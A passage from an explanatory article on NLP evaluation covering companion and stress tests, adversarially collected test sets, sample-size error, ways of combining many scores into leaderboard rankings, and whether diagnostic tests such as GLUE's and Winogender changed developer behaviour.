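The trick fails on the 280 other clips, where the reversed answers were right 0.7% of the time. The average across the two groups was about 48%, roughly what guessing would give. The general remedy is to include control items like these, on which the opposite shortcut fails, and to report the two scores together. HANS has such items for each of its three rules.

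Wang and colleagues also found that adding the transcript to the muted video lowered the scores of three video-capable models by 46 to 53 points on the 620 clips. This is stronger evidence that the words misled the models, because nothing else about the clips had changed.

### Test sets chosen because a model fails them

Bowman and Dahl proposed four criteria for a good benchmark:

- **Validity:** a higher score should mean that a model is better at the task. The test must cover the full range of relevant language and skills, and artefacts must not allow a near-human score.
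- **Reliable labels:** the answers should be right, and the test should deal properly with items on which careful people disagree.
- **Statistical power:** the test should be large and hard enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
- **Bias:** the test should reveal harmful social biases and not reward them.

They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four. They also argued against the popular practice of making a benchmark harder by keeping only the items that a chosen model, the adversary, gets wrong. This guarantees that model a low score, but it can reward other models for being "different without being better."

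Suppose an adversary gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and those 100 become the new test. One rival also gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong, but only ten of those are in the new test. A second rival gets 50 wrong, all of them in the new test.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | Accuracy on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 90% | 0% |
| Rival with different errors | 90% | 90% |
| Rival with fewer errors | 95% | 50% |

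The best model comes second on the new test, far behind a model no better than the adversary. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could seek this advantage deliberately by avoiding the text the adversary was pretrained on. The selection also removes items that test skills the adversary has mastered, so the test no longer measures whether new models have them.

Bowman and other researchers then tested the argument in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). They used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, training many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the text and removing the test items that these classifiers reliably got right. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% (chance is 33%) on the items left by the strongest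 adversary.

The ranking changed with the choice of adversary. Models usually fell several places when the adversary was built on the same pretrained network as they were, and none rose. Some of this movement is probably noise, because a few answers can move a model several places when all the scores are between 35% and 45%. Phang and colleagues also found that stronger adversaries left more items on which the original annotators had disagreed, so a model could lose points for a defensible answer.

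The same selection could make a competent person look incompetent. Careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority label, and any one of them would score zero on a test made only of their own disagreements. Bowman concludes in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks* that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability.

Companion tests can have a milder form of this problem. Naik and colleagues based their stress tests on the errors of the Residual-Stacked-Encoder, which may partly explain why that model came last on the negation test. The effect should be weaker than in Phang and colleagues' experiment, because Naik and colleagues generated items by rule rather than keeping only those the model failed.

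SNLI's Hard set fits the definition of an adversarial test more closely, but its adversary was a classifier that was not given the premise. A model that makes the same errors as that classifier is probably using the same artefacts, which the Hard set is meant to detect.

### The defence of adversarial collection

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) make the opposing case in *Dynabench*. They argue that a model's worst performance matters more than its average when it deals with the public in critical settings. On their website, also called Dynabench, people write examples to fool a current model, and others check the labels. Developers train a better model on the results, and the process repeats. Kiela and colleagues also argue that a test that keeps changing will not become too easy.

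They accept several objections and suggest remedies. Using several different models as adversaries makes the test depend less on the quirks of one. Testing on all earlier rounds and on good fixed test sets guards against models that learn the latest examples and forget older ones. They admit they can't account for models that don't exist yet. An adversarial example also costs about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, though the resulting tests might last longer.

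The best evidence for the method concerns training. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues had crowdworkers write hypotheses for ten passages over 20 rounds. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round, while a second group wrote without a model. Experts wrote a separate test, also without a model. Training on the second group's data produced better results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the other.

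The test used the same ten passages as the training data, so it is uncertain how far the gain would carry over to new text. Progress can also stall after three rounds, as *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) proves.

The two sides partly agree. Bowman considers adversarial collection promising for training data, for studying how models behave and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. Kiela and colleagues want ordinary test sets alongside the adversarial ones. An adversarial set can therefore be a useful companion test for finding weaknesses, but Phang and colleagues' results are a good reason not to rank models by it.

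### Underclaiming

Even a sound failure result applies only to the models tested. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns against describing current systems as less capable than they are, and uses adversarial SQuAD as the leading example. Long after better models had appeared, researchers still cited Jia and Liang's results on it as evidence that neural networks are brittle. Linzen, for example, cited them in 2020 to support a claim about "current deep learning systems."

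The table gives F1 scores for the best SQuAD model in the 2017 study and for two later ones.

| Model | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On AddOneSent, where the choice of distracting sentence doesn't depend on the model, the gap shrank from 31 points to 12 in two years. People lost 3.4 points on the same test, so the weakness had not disappeared by 2019.

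Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all of them analyses of pretrained language models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. A reader who compares the successes of the newest models with the published failures of older ones will misjudge both. BERT, for instance, did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's pronoun-resolution task, while DeBERTa scored 96%.

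Bowman argues that exaggerating AI systems' weaknesses backfires, though it might seem the safer mistake because it discourages companies from using unreliable systems. A company that sees a system working well for its purposes has little reason to believe researchers who say that the system understands nothing, and may then ignore the same researchers' accurate warnings about bias. Such exaggeration also makes it harder to prepare for the effects of more capable systems.

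Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was built to trick that model or a similar one. For Breaking NLI, this would mean stating that ESIM lacked BERT's pretraining and that BERT nearly solved the test about a year later.

### Sample size and repeated training

A small companion set can also produce a failure, or a difference between two models, by chance. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, the approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is:

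p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that gets 160 of 200 items right, *p* is 0.80 and the square root is 0.028, so the margin is 5.5 points. The model's accuracy on items of this kind could plausibly be between 74.5% and 85.5%. With 2,000 items, the margin would be 1.8 points.

A comparison between two models on the same items depends on how often they disagree. Suppose a second model gets 168 of the 200 right. If the models disagree on only eight items and the second is right on all of them, two equally good models would show a gap at least this large by chance less than 1% of the time. If they disagree on 40 items, with the second right on 24 and the first on 16, the figure is about 27%. The scores are 80% and 84% in both cases, so readers need the item-by-item results to tell the two cases apart.

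High scores make the problem worse. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. The hundredfold increase looks too high. A difference one tenth the size would require 100 times as many items if the variance stayed the same, but results vary less near 100%, so the usual formula gives about a twelvefold increase. That would still be tens of thousands of items, far more than most handwritten companion sets contain.

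These calculations assume the items are independent, but items built from one template often aren't. If 200 items come from ten templates, and a model gets either all or none of a template's items right, the test provides about as much information as ten items. The margin of error around a score of 80% would then be roughly 25 points.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured the effect of such similarity. They trained several models ten times each, changing only the random starting conditions. Scores on SNLI and MultiNLI hardly changed, but the best and worst runs of the same model could differ by about four points on HANS and ten on the numerical stress test. After an adjustment for the size of the test sets, one model's scores varied 27 times as much on the numerical test as on MultiNLI.

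To explain this, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of a model's accuracy across training runs into two parts. If cᵢ is 1 when the model gets item *i* right and 0 when it gets it wrong, then for *N* items:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × [Σᵢ Var(cᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)]

The first sum measures how much each answer varies on its own, and the second measures how much the answers change together. On the unstable tests, the second sum was much larger. When a retrained model changed its answer to one item, it tended to change its answers to many similar items too, so adding more items from the same templates would not have steadied the score.

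A low score from a single training run may therefore be bad luck. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both parts of the variance over several runs, and building tests with more varied language. *ConjNLI* (2020), a companion test for sentences with conjunctions, provides some evidence that variety helps. Over ten training runs, RoBERTa averaged 64.5% on it, with a standard deviation of only 0.59 points.

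## Combining many test scores into a ranking

Each companion test adds another score, and a developer who has run a dozen of them still has to choose one model. The choice is harder with suites that measure many abilities, because some produce about a hundred results per model.

### Suites that cover many abilities

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took an idea from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without looking at how it works inside. Their method, CheckList, is a grid. The rows are abilities that most language tasks need, and the researchers suggest ten to start with, including vocabulary, names, the order of events, negation, pronouns and fairness. The columns are three types of test:

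- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple items with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour. A template can produce hundreds of them by varying the words in a sentence such as "I didn't love the food."
- **Invariance tests** make a change that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline.
- **Directional expectation tests** make a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

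The last two types need no labelled data, because they compare a model's answers before and after the change.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on sentiment analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in 2019, and on BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. The table shows some of the failure rates as percentages.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
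|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name (invariance) | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase (directional) | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| An opinion that has changed over time (minimum functionality) | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "The food is not poor" (minimum functionality) | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" (minimum functionality) | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

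The researchers chose to print tests with high failure rates, so these figures don't describe the models' typical behaviour. But they show how little the main test set revealed. About 18% of its film reviews contain a negation, and BERT got 91.5% of those right, yet it failed most of the simple sentences in the last row.

A second task, from GLUE, was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Both BERT and RoBERTa had exceeded human accuracy on it. RoBERTa made no errors on pairs in which a negation changes the meaning, such as becoming "a biased person" and becoming "a person who is not biased." But it failed 88.6% of the pairs in which a negation cancels out an opposite, such as "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative." A model that labeled two questions as different whenever one contained a negation would produce both results, and the first test alone would not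 reveal this flaw.

Some failures belong in more than one row. Ribeiro and colleagues gave short texts of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is" to a BERT model trained on SQuAD and asked it who was a doctor. It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the woman was not the doctor, it wrongly picked her only 3.2% of the time. A developer who looked only at the average negation score would miss the stereotype.

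The grid also helps people think of tests. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with experience in language processing to spend two hours testing BERT on the question-pair task. Those working unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those given the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had the template tool found 6.2. Most of the gain came from the list, though each group had only six people. In a separate five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's service found many bugs it hadn't known about. It also tested some abilities it already had benchmarks for, such as negation, more thoroughly than before.

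CheckList's simplest tests are written from scratch. A contrast set starts from an item in an existing test set and adds close variants of it. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines the set for an item *x* as any sample from its neighbourhood:

C(x) ⊂ {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here *x′* is an edited input, *y′* is its correct answer, *d* measures how far apart two inputs are, and ε limits the size of the edit. For the SNLI premise "Two dogs are running through a field," changing the hypothesis from "There are animals outdoors" to "There are animals indoors" replaces one word and turns an entailment into a contradiction. A model that links the word "animals" with entailment will get the first hypothesis right and the second wrong.

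As with CondaQA's group consistency, a model is consistent on a contrast set only if it answers every item in it correctly.

Two teams that each fill in CheckList's grid with their own tests can't compare their results. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) uses a table fixed in advance. Its core version has 16 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a subject area and a language, and seven categories of measurement, including accuracy, robustness and efficiency. The researchers could fill 98 of the resulting 112 cells. HELM measures robustness across most of the scenarios rather than in a separate test for one task. Choosing a model from 98 separate numbers is impractical, so someone has to combine them.

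### Three models and six rules

Suppose three models have taken a main test and three companion tests, with these scores:

| Model | Main | Word meaning | Negation | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| B | 88 | 80 | 78 | 85 |
| C | 85 | 84 | 82 | 82 |

Model A looks like the shortcut users of earlier sections, with a high main score and large performance gaps. Different rules produce different winners:

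| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main score only | 92 | 88 | 85 | A |
| Half the weight on the main score, a sixth on each other | 76.8 | 84.5 | 83.8 | B |
| Equal mean | 69.25 | 82.75 | 83.25 | C |
| Worst score | 55 | 78 | 82 | C |
| At least 80 on every companion test | fails | fails | passes | C |
| Pareto-efficient (no other model is at least as good on every test and better on one) | yes | yes | yes | three-way tie |

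The ranking by weighted mean depends on how much weight the main score gets. If the three companion tests share the remaining weight equally, C ranks first when the main score has less than about 36% of the weight, B ranks first between 36% and 83%, and A ranks first above that. Each of the three developers could therefore truthfully advertise first place under some set of weights.

*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) addresses whether a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another, which is where these rules differ. A mean allows this without limit, while ranking by the worst score doesn't allow it at all. The paper also points out that adding scores assumes they are comparable, so that a point on a negation test is worth a fixed number of points on a fairness test.

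Weighting all tests equally still takes a position, because the weight each skill gets depends on which tests are in the suite. Adding a second negation test to the example would double the weight of negation. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, measured this effect on SuperGLUE with 55 models. They ranked the models by mean score on each of the 70 possible sets of four of its eight tasks, and six different models came first in at least one ranking. Almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed on the top three places.

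An equally weighted mean also gives more influence to tests on which scores vary widely. The three models' scores span seven points on the main test but 27 on negation, so negation contributes nearly four times as much to the differences between their averages. A developer may want a companion test to have this extra influence, but it would be a mistake if the spread came from faulty items.

The choice of weights also affects rankings within a single test set, where ordinary accuracy counts every item equally. In *How Robust are Model Rankings*, Mishra and Arunkumar (2021) scored ten sentiment models with more weight on harder items. Eight of the ten changed rank when "hard" meant difficult for simple classifiers, and nine did when it meant unlike the training data.

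Mishra and Arunkumar also concluded that accuracy inflates performance, because their scores were lower. Part of that drop comes from the scoring formula. In one of their main schemes, a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so with equal weights a model that is 85% accurate would score 85 − 15 = 70. This doesn't affect the changes in rank, which are the more useful result.

### Exchange rates and the Dynascore

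Combining accuracy with memory use or speed requires an exchange rate, since the units differ. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed estimating this rate from the models themselves. Dynaboard is a leaderboard system for the Dynabench website. Developers upload the model rather than its answers, and the site runs every model on the same hardware. It measures task performance, speed, memory, fairness and robustness. To measure fairness, it changes names or gendered words in the test items, for example "James" to "Jamal," and counts how often the model's answer stays the same.

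To find the exchange rate between a measure *M* and performance, Ma and colleagues sort the *n* models from best to worst performance. They divide the difference in *M* between each model and the next by the difference in performance, ignore the sign, and average the results:

AMRS(M, perf) = average over *i* of |M(xᵢ) − M(xᵢ₊₁)| / |perf(xᵢ) − perf(xᵢ₊₁)|

AMRS stands for average marginal rate of substitution, a term from economics for how much of one good people give up to get more of another. If models typically give up half a gigabyte of saved memory for each extra point of accuracy, a gigabyte saved is worth two points. The composite score, the Dynascore, converts every measure into points of performance and takes a weighted mean:

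Dynascore(x) = Σ_M w_M × M(x) / AMRS(M, perf)

By default, performance gets half the weight and the other measures split the other half equally. Ma and colleagues rejected equal weights because a program that always gives the same answer is fast, small, and perfectly fair and robust by these measures, just as it would have perfect gender parity on Winogender.

The method gives an odd result for companion tests. In the three-model example, A and B differ by 23 points on negation and four on the main test, a ratio of 5.75. B and C differ by four points on negation and three on the main test, a ratio of 1.33. The two ratios average 3.54, so each point of negation is worth only 0.28 points of the main score. With the same weights as before, B scores 57.8, A 56.7 and C 56.5, which moves A from a distant third to second.

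It rose because the formula gives a measure less weight when models differ more on it. That is reasonable for memory, where a wide spread may only reflect the choice of unit. But a companion test is meant to produce a wide spread between models that use a shortcut and models that don't, so it counts less the better it separates them.

The rate also reflects what developers have built rather than what users want. It assumes that developers trade one quality for another, but because the calculation ignores the sign, it counts a trade even when one model beats the next on both measures. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are estimates and describe them as a starting point for users to adjust.

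The published Dynascore results suggest that the extra measures hardly affected the order. On natural language inference, the four measures other than performance together added between 3.9 and 4.1 points to the score of each of the five transformers, although they nominally had half the weight. Those five ranked in the same order as they did on performance alone. Across all four tasks, only two pairs of neighbouring entries changed places. One pair was BERT and T5 on hate speech, which were 0.01 points apart in performance. The other was a simple word-based classifier and a program that always gave the most common answer.

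Chia, Attanasio and colleagues (2023), in *E Pluribus Unum*, describe an exchange rate that went wrong in the other direction. They had organised EvalRS 2022, a competition with 50 teams to recommend songs to listeners. The score combined accuracy with fairness to different groups of listeners and artists, and with tests such as whether a wrong recommendation was at least similar to the right one. To put the measures on one scale, the organisers computed how far each entry had moved from a baseline towards the best earlier entry:

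adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (best − baseline)

If the best earlier entry beat the baseline by ten points on accuracy and by one on fairness, a one-point gain in fairness would count as much as a ten-point gain in accuracy. The organisers had meant to give fairness slightly more weight than accuracy, but they later estimated from all the entries that fairness between more and less active listeners had effectively counted 14 times as much. The exact figure depends on their assumption of a straight-line trade-off, but the official weights alone would have badly misled a developer.

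### Thresholds and Pareto fronts

A minimum threshold on each test avoids the need for exchange rates between tests. A model that misses the threshold on any test is excluded, however well it scores on the others. The threshold is hard to set, and the choice can change the winner. With a threshold of 80 on each companion test, only C passes. At 75, B also passes and ranks first because its main score is higher than C's.

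Sampling error makes this worse. On a 200-item test, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so B's 78 on negation is not clearly below the cutoff. Ranking by the worst score has a similar weakness, because one companion test with bad labels could determine the whole ranking.

Developers also aim for the threshold. EvalRS gave a score of zero to any entry below a minimum accuracy, since fairness is easier to achieve when accuracy is low. Many teams submitted systems just above the minimum and competed on the other measures. Chia and colleagues regarded this as unintentional gaming that went against the spirit of the contest. Some entries that scored zero ranked high under a scoring rule the organisers devised afterwards.

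Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, wanted a ranking without weights or thresholds. They studied HotpotQA, a benchmark on which a system answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. The HotpotQA leaderboard ranks systems by one combined score. They had people rate ten systems and found that the score agreed less with these ratings for newer systems than for older ones. Each system had only five raters, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it is what one would expect if developers had learned to raise the score without helping users.

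Their alternative ranks models by Pareto fronts:

1. Find every model that no other model beats, meaning that none is at least as good on all measures and better on one. These models share first place.
2. Remove them and repeat the search among the rest. The models found this time share second place.
3. Continue until every model has a place.

Rescaling a measure doesn't change the ranking, because only the order of the scores matters. But adding measures makes it easier for a system to be unbeaten. Schuff and colleagues ranked 15 systems, the ten real ones and five artificial ones, on six human measures, such as how useful the explanation was and how long people took. Eight systems tied for first place, including an artificial one that gave random answers with the correct supporting sentences.

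Pareto fronts are a poor defence against shortcuts. The model with the highest main score always belongs to the first front, however badly it does on the other tests, because no other model can match it on that score. Model A would keep its share of first place even if it scored zero on all three companion tests. Schuff and colleagues recognise that a developer can reach the first front by optimising a single measure. They find it more convincing when a model forms a new front, which requires beating all the current leaders.

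### Votes that go in circles

Another way to avoid comparing points is to treat each test's ranking of the models as a vote. HELM's usual summary, the mean win rate, works this way. It averages how often a model beats the others and orders models the same way as their average rank.

Adding a model that has no chance of winning can change which model has the best average rank, even when the other models' scores stay the same. In the example, B and C tie with an average rank of 1.75. Suppose a new model D scores 86 on the main test and comes last on the other three. D ranks between B and C on the main test, so C's average rank falls to 2.0 and B wins. If D instead scored 82 on word meaning and came last on the other three tests, C would win.

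Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found that adding a model to a ranking can reverse the order of two others. They used HELM's results for 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and ranked the models by accuracy, response time and output length. On high school world history, adding Llama 2, the least accurate model compared, reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

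Deciding each pair of models by majority vote avoids this problem but can produce a circle. On formal logic, the three measures rank three models as follows:

| Place | Accuracy | Response time | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. No ranking can agree with all three results. Gordienko and colleagues found circular results like this in 51 subjects by searching different sets of three measures. Their search shows that such results are easy to find, but not that a typical leaderboard has them.

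The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid every such problem. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a coherent order while meeting three conditions:

- No single voter always decides the result.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the final ranking.
- The order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.

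Zhang and Hardt applied the theorem to benchmarks with many tasks in 2024 and, as Gordienko and colleagues report, found a trade-off between diversity and stability. When all the tasks rank the models alike, adding a new model is unlikely to change the order of the others. The more the tasks' rankings differ, the more easily that order can change. Companion tests are meant to give different results from the main test when a model uses a shortcut. Those differences make a ranking that includes companion tests more informative, but they also tend to make it less stable.

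Arrow's result covers every possible pattern of votes, and real tests may not produce the troublesome ones. Gordienko and colleagues proved that majority voting works if the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it. The three-model example meets this condition with the line A, B, C. The main test ranks A first, fairness ranks B first, and the other two rank C first. B and C each beat A by three tests to one and tie with each other, so there is no circle. In the HELM data, the condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that the researchers tried.

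Arrow's theorem does not apply to a plain mean of scores, because each model's mean depends only on its own results. But taking a mean assumes that points on different tests are comparable. The Dynascore relies on the same assumption and is also unstable, because every new model changes the rates used to convert between scores.

### Letting users choose, or publishing several rankings

If the right weights depend on the user, the leaderboard could let the user set them. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* proposed an interface that re-ranks models as the user changes the weights, with filters to exclude models by criteria such as size. Dynaboard implemented adjustable weights.

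For a group with common needs, such as programmers of multiplayer games, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggested estimating the weights by asking what people would pay for a faster model of the same quality. Another method is to infer the weights from which models people actually use, though companies seldom publish usage figures. Unlike the Dynascore, either method would base the exchange rate on users' preferences.

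Adjustable weights still need a default, and many readers will probably never change it. Ma and colleagues expected researchers to quote the default Dynascore in papers as if it were a fixed measurement, and planned to put warnings on the site. They advise anyone who quotes a Dynascore to include the date, the datasets and the weights.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, propose publishing a small portfolio of rankings. They examined about 89,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. The votes covered 52 models and 116 languages. The single global ranking gave the winning model at least a 70% chance of winning in only about one vote in ten. Rankings for separate language families were very different. Grok 4 was in the top five overall but came last of the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic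 family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

The researchers fitted 389 rankings to different groups of votes and searched for a few that would together cover many of the votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the losing answer a probability no higher than a chosen limit λ. At the limit they highlight, five rankings together covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21%.

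This comparison overstates how well the portfolio predicts votes, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it. Two exactly opposite rankings, with wide enough gaps between the models, would cover every vote without containing any information. The rankings were also tested on the votes used to fit them, and a group needed only 50 votes to qualify, which is very few for ranking up to 52 models. A better test would assign each new vote to a ranking by its language before checking the prediction.

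Moondra and colleagues also report that most votes cancel out, meaning that an opposite vote on the same pair of models offsets each one. They put the share at nearly two thirds in one place and 72% in another. But votes on closely matched models cancel even when everyone has similar tastes. If one model beats another 64% of the time, 72% of the votes on that pair cancel. The differences between languages are more persuasive, since grouping the votes by language separated the models much more than random grouping did. A Hebrew speaker choosing a model has good reason to want more than the global ranking, even if the case for exactly five rankings is weak.

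### Hidden in the average or ignored in a column

Averaging companion tests into the headline score can hide the weaknesses they were meant to reveal, especially in a large suite. In a suite of four tests, a model that scores 50 points below its rivals on negation loses 12.5 points from its mean. In a suite of 20, it loses 2.5, which it can recover by scoring about 2.6 points higher on each of the other 19. Averaging all the cells in HELM's table, which has far more than 20, would shrink the loss further.

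Keeping the results in separate columns preserves the information, but readers may look only at the first column. Linzen made this complaint about GLUE's task scores. Dynaboard also kept some results separate. It ran inference models on HANS, the stress tests and Winogender, which were the tests most likely to expose a shortcut in those models, but left all three out of the ranking. The ranking used the test sets of SNLI and MultiNLI and a set of adversarial examples.

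Setting thresholds on a few companion tests and ranking the models that pass by their main score avoids both problems better than the other rules do. High scores elsewhere can't offset a failure, and a reader who looks only at the ranking still sees the failure's effect, because Model A isn't in it. In EvalRS, the minimum applied to accuracy, and teams neglected the main task once they had reached it. Aiming for the threshold does less harm here, because a developer who does just enough to score 80 on negation and then returns to the main task has still fixed most of the weakness, provided the test items are new to the model.

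This arrangement suits only tests sound enough to justify excluding a model. Breaking NLI would not qualify by itself, because a model could pass by always answering "contradiction." Nor would a fairness score if a program can get the maximum by giving the same answer to every item. A threshold on HANS would have to apply separately to the items where the shortcut gives the right answer and those where it gives the wrong one.

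## Whether companion tests changed what developers do

A threshold or separate column for companion tests helps only if developers run the tests and publish the results. Even then, the tests may expose a weakness without discouraging it. Showing that they expose weaknesses takes different evidence from showing that they discourage them.

Researchers can show that a test exposes a weakness by giving it to a model with a good headline score, including control items, and checking whether the model does worse than the headline score suggests. HANS meets this standard. Showing that a test discourages shortcuts requires evidence that a developer built, trained or chose a model differently because of it. A rising score is not enough, because newer models tend to improve on many tests at once. The best evidence would come from two similar leaderboards, only one of which counted the companion scores.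 GLUE and SuperGLUE provide part of that comparison, since both required developers to run companion tests but left the results out of the ranking.

### GLUE's diagnostic set

GLUE came with an expert-written diagnostic set of 1,100 natural language inference examples. Wang and colleagues first listed 33 phenomena in four groups: word meaning, sentence structure, logic and knowledge. For each example, they took a sentence from a source such as a news story, Reddit or Wikipedia and edited it in two ways, keeping the two versions as similar as possible. They then labelled the pair in both directions. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not entail "I have never seen a hummingbird," but the second sentence does entail the first.

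Since 42% of the examples are entailments, a model could get 42% right by always answering "entailment". Wang and colleagues therefore scored the set with a correlation coefficient called R₃, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for uninformed guessing. They also used Gururangan and colleagues' method to check for artefacts. Classifiers trained on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI got 32.7% and 36.4% of the diagnostic examples right, close to chance. This shows that the cues in those two collections don't work on the diagnostic set, though the set might still have cues of its own.

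Six language researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of 100 examples. The best of the original baseline models scored 0.28, and it was not the model with the best GLUE average. These two models had the same design but different training:

| Training | GLUE average | MultiNLI, matched | Diagnostic set (R₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tasks together | 70.0 | 74.1% | 0.22 |
| Each task separately | 66.5 | 76.9% | 0.28 |

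The leaderboard would put the first model ahead, although the second was better at inference. The diagnostic set tests only the part of a system trained on MultiNLI, so it can't show which model is better overall. But someone who needed a model for inference would have learned something from the diagnostic set that the average didn't show.

Wang and colleagues report that by July 2019 the best GLUE average had passed the estimate of human performance, while the best diagnostic score was only 0.42. Models had improved on double negation but still did worse than chance on some other phenomena, including the way "not" reverses an inference. For example, if people have set the time of a meeting, they have considered it, so if they have not considered it, they have not set it. The early GLUE models often got the direction of such inferences wrong.

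The diagnostic set clearly exposed a weakness that the headline score did not show, but there is little sign that it discouraged developers from building models with such weaknesses. The website required every team to submit diagnostic answers and displayed the results, but, as Linzen observed, they never attracted as much attention as the headline score. Wang and colleagues had not intended them to compete with that score. They offered the set as a tool for analysing errors and said explicitly that it was not a benchmark.

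GLUE's pronoun-resolution task, another small test, did count towards the average, making up a ninth of the score. At first no model beat the 65.1% that came from always giving the most common answer, and many teams submitted that answer for every example. In 2019, researchers found a way to generate extra training examples for the task, and the best accuracy rose to 90.4%. That 25.3-point gain adds 2.8 points to the average, more than twice the margin by which the best model then outscored people.

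This suggests that developers work on what counts toward the score, but the comparison is imperfect because the task comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test of common sense that researchers had other reasons to work on.

### The missing Winogender results

SuperGLUE had a stricter rule. To get test scores on any of its tasks, developers also had to run their model on Winogender, which tests whether a pronoun's gender changes a model's answer. Bowman and Dahl found that a large majority of papers with SuperGLUE test scores left out the Winogender result, including the papers that introduced T5 and DeBERTa. They don't give a count, so the size of the majority is uncertain, but Bowman helped build both GLUE and SuperGLUE and was well placed to notice the pattern.

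The rule did make some results public. Bowman and Dahl learned of T5's sensitivity to gender from the SuperGLUE leaderboard. Readers who knew where to look could find the figure there, but the T5 paper did not report it.

Incentives plausibly explain why authors left out the Winogender result, though none of these critics surveyed them. Including it brought no reward because it did not affect a model's rank. It could also be embarrassing, and Bowman and Dahl describe such figures as "potentially unflattering." Reviewers apparently didn't demand it either, since so many papers appeared without it.

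Some omissions may have been innocent. BERT's high gender parity, for example, meant little because its accuracy was close to guessing, so an author short of space could reasonably leave it out. Lack of space would not justify omitting T5's result, which did reveal a problem.

In the EvalRS competition, by contrast, fairness counted towards the ranking, and many teams put the extra measures ahead of accuracy. Together with GLUE's pronoun task, this is the best evidence that a test's weight in the ranking affects what developers do more than whether they have to run it.

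### Proposals for enforcing reporting

Bowman and Dahl suggest several ways to get bias results into papers. Reviewers could come to expect them, conferences and journals could require them, or the profession could introduce licensing standards. A leaderboard could also release only a combined score, so that nobody could quote the main result alone:

combined score = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × bias score

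Here *w* is the weight of the bias test. A combined score would give developers a reason to care about bias, but readers could no longer see how biased a model was. Developers might also find a way around it. If the bias score were gender parity, a team could submit its real answers to the main test and the same answer to every Winogender item, which guarantees 100% parity. A team that knew *w* could then calculate its main score and publish that. SuperGLUE allowed six submissions a month, more than enough for this. A site that runs the models itself, as Dynaboard does, would prevent the trick because developers never submit answers.

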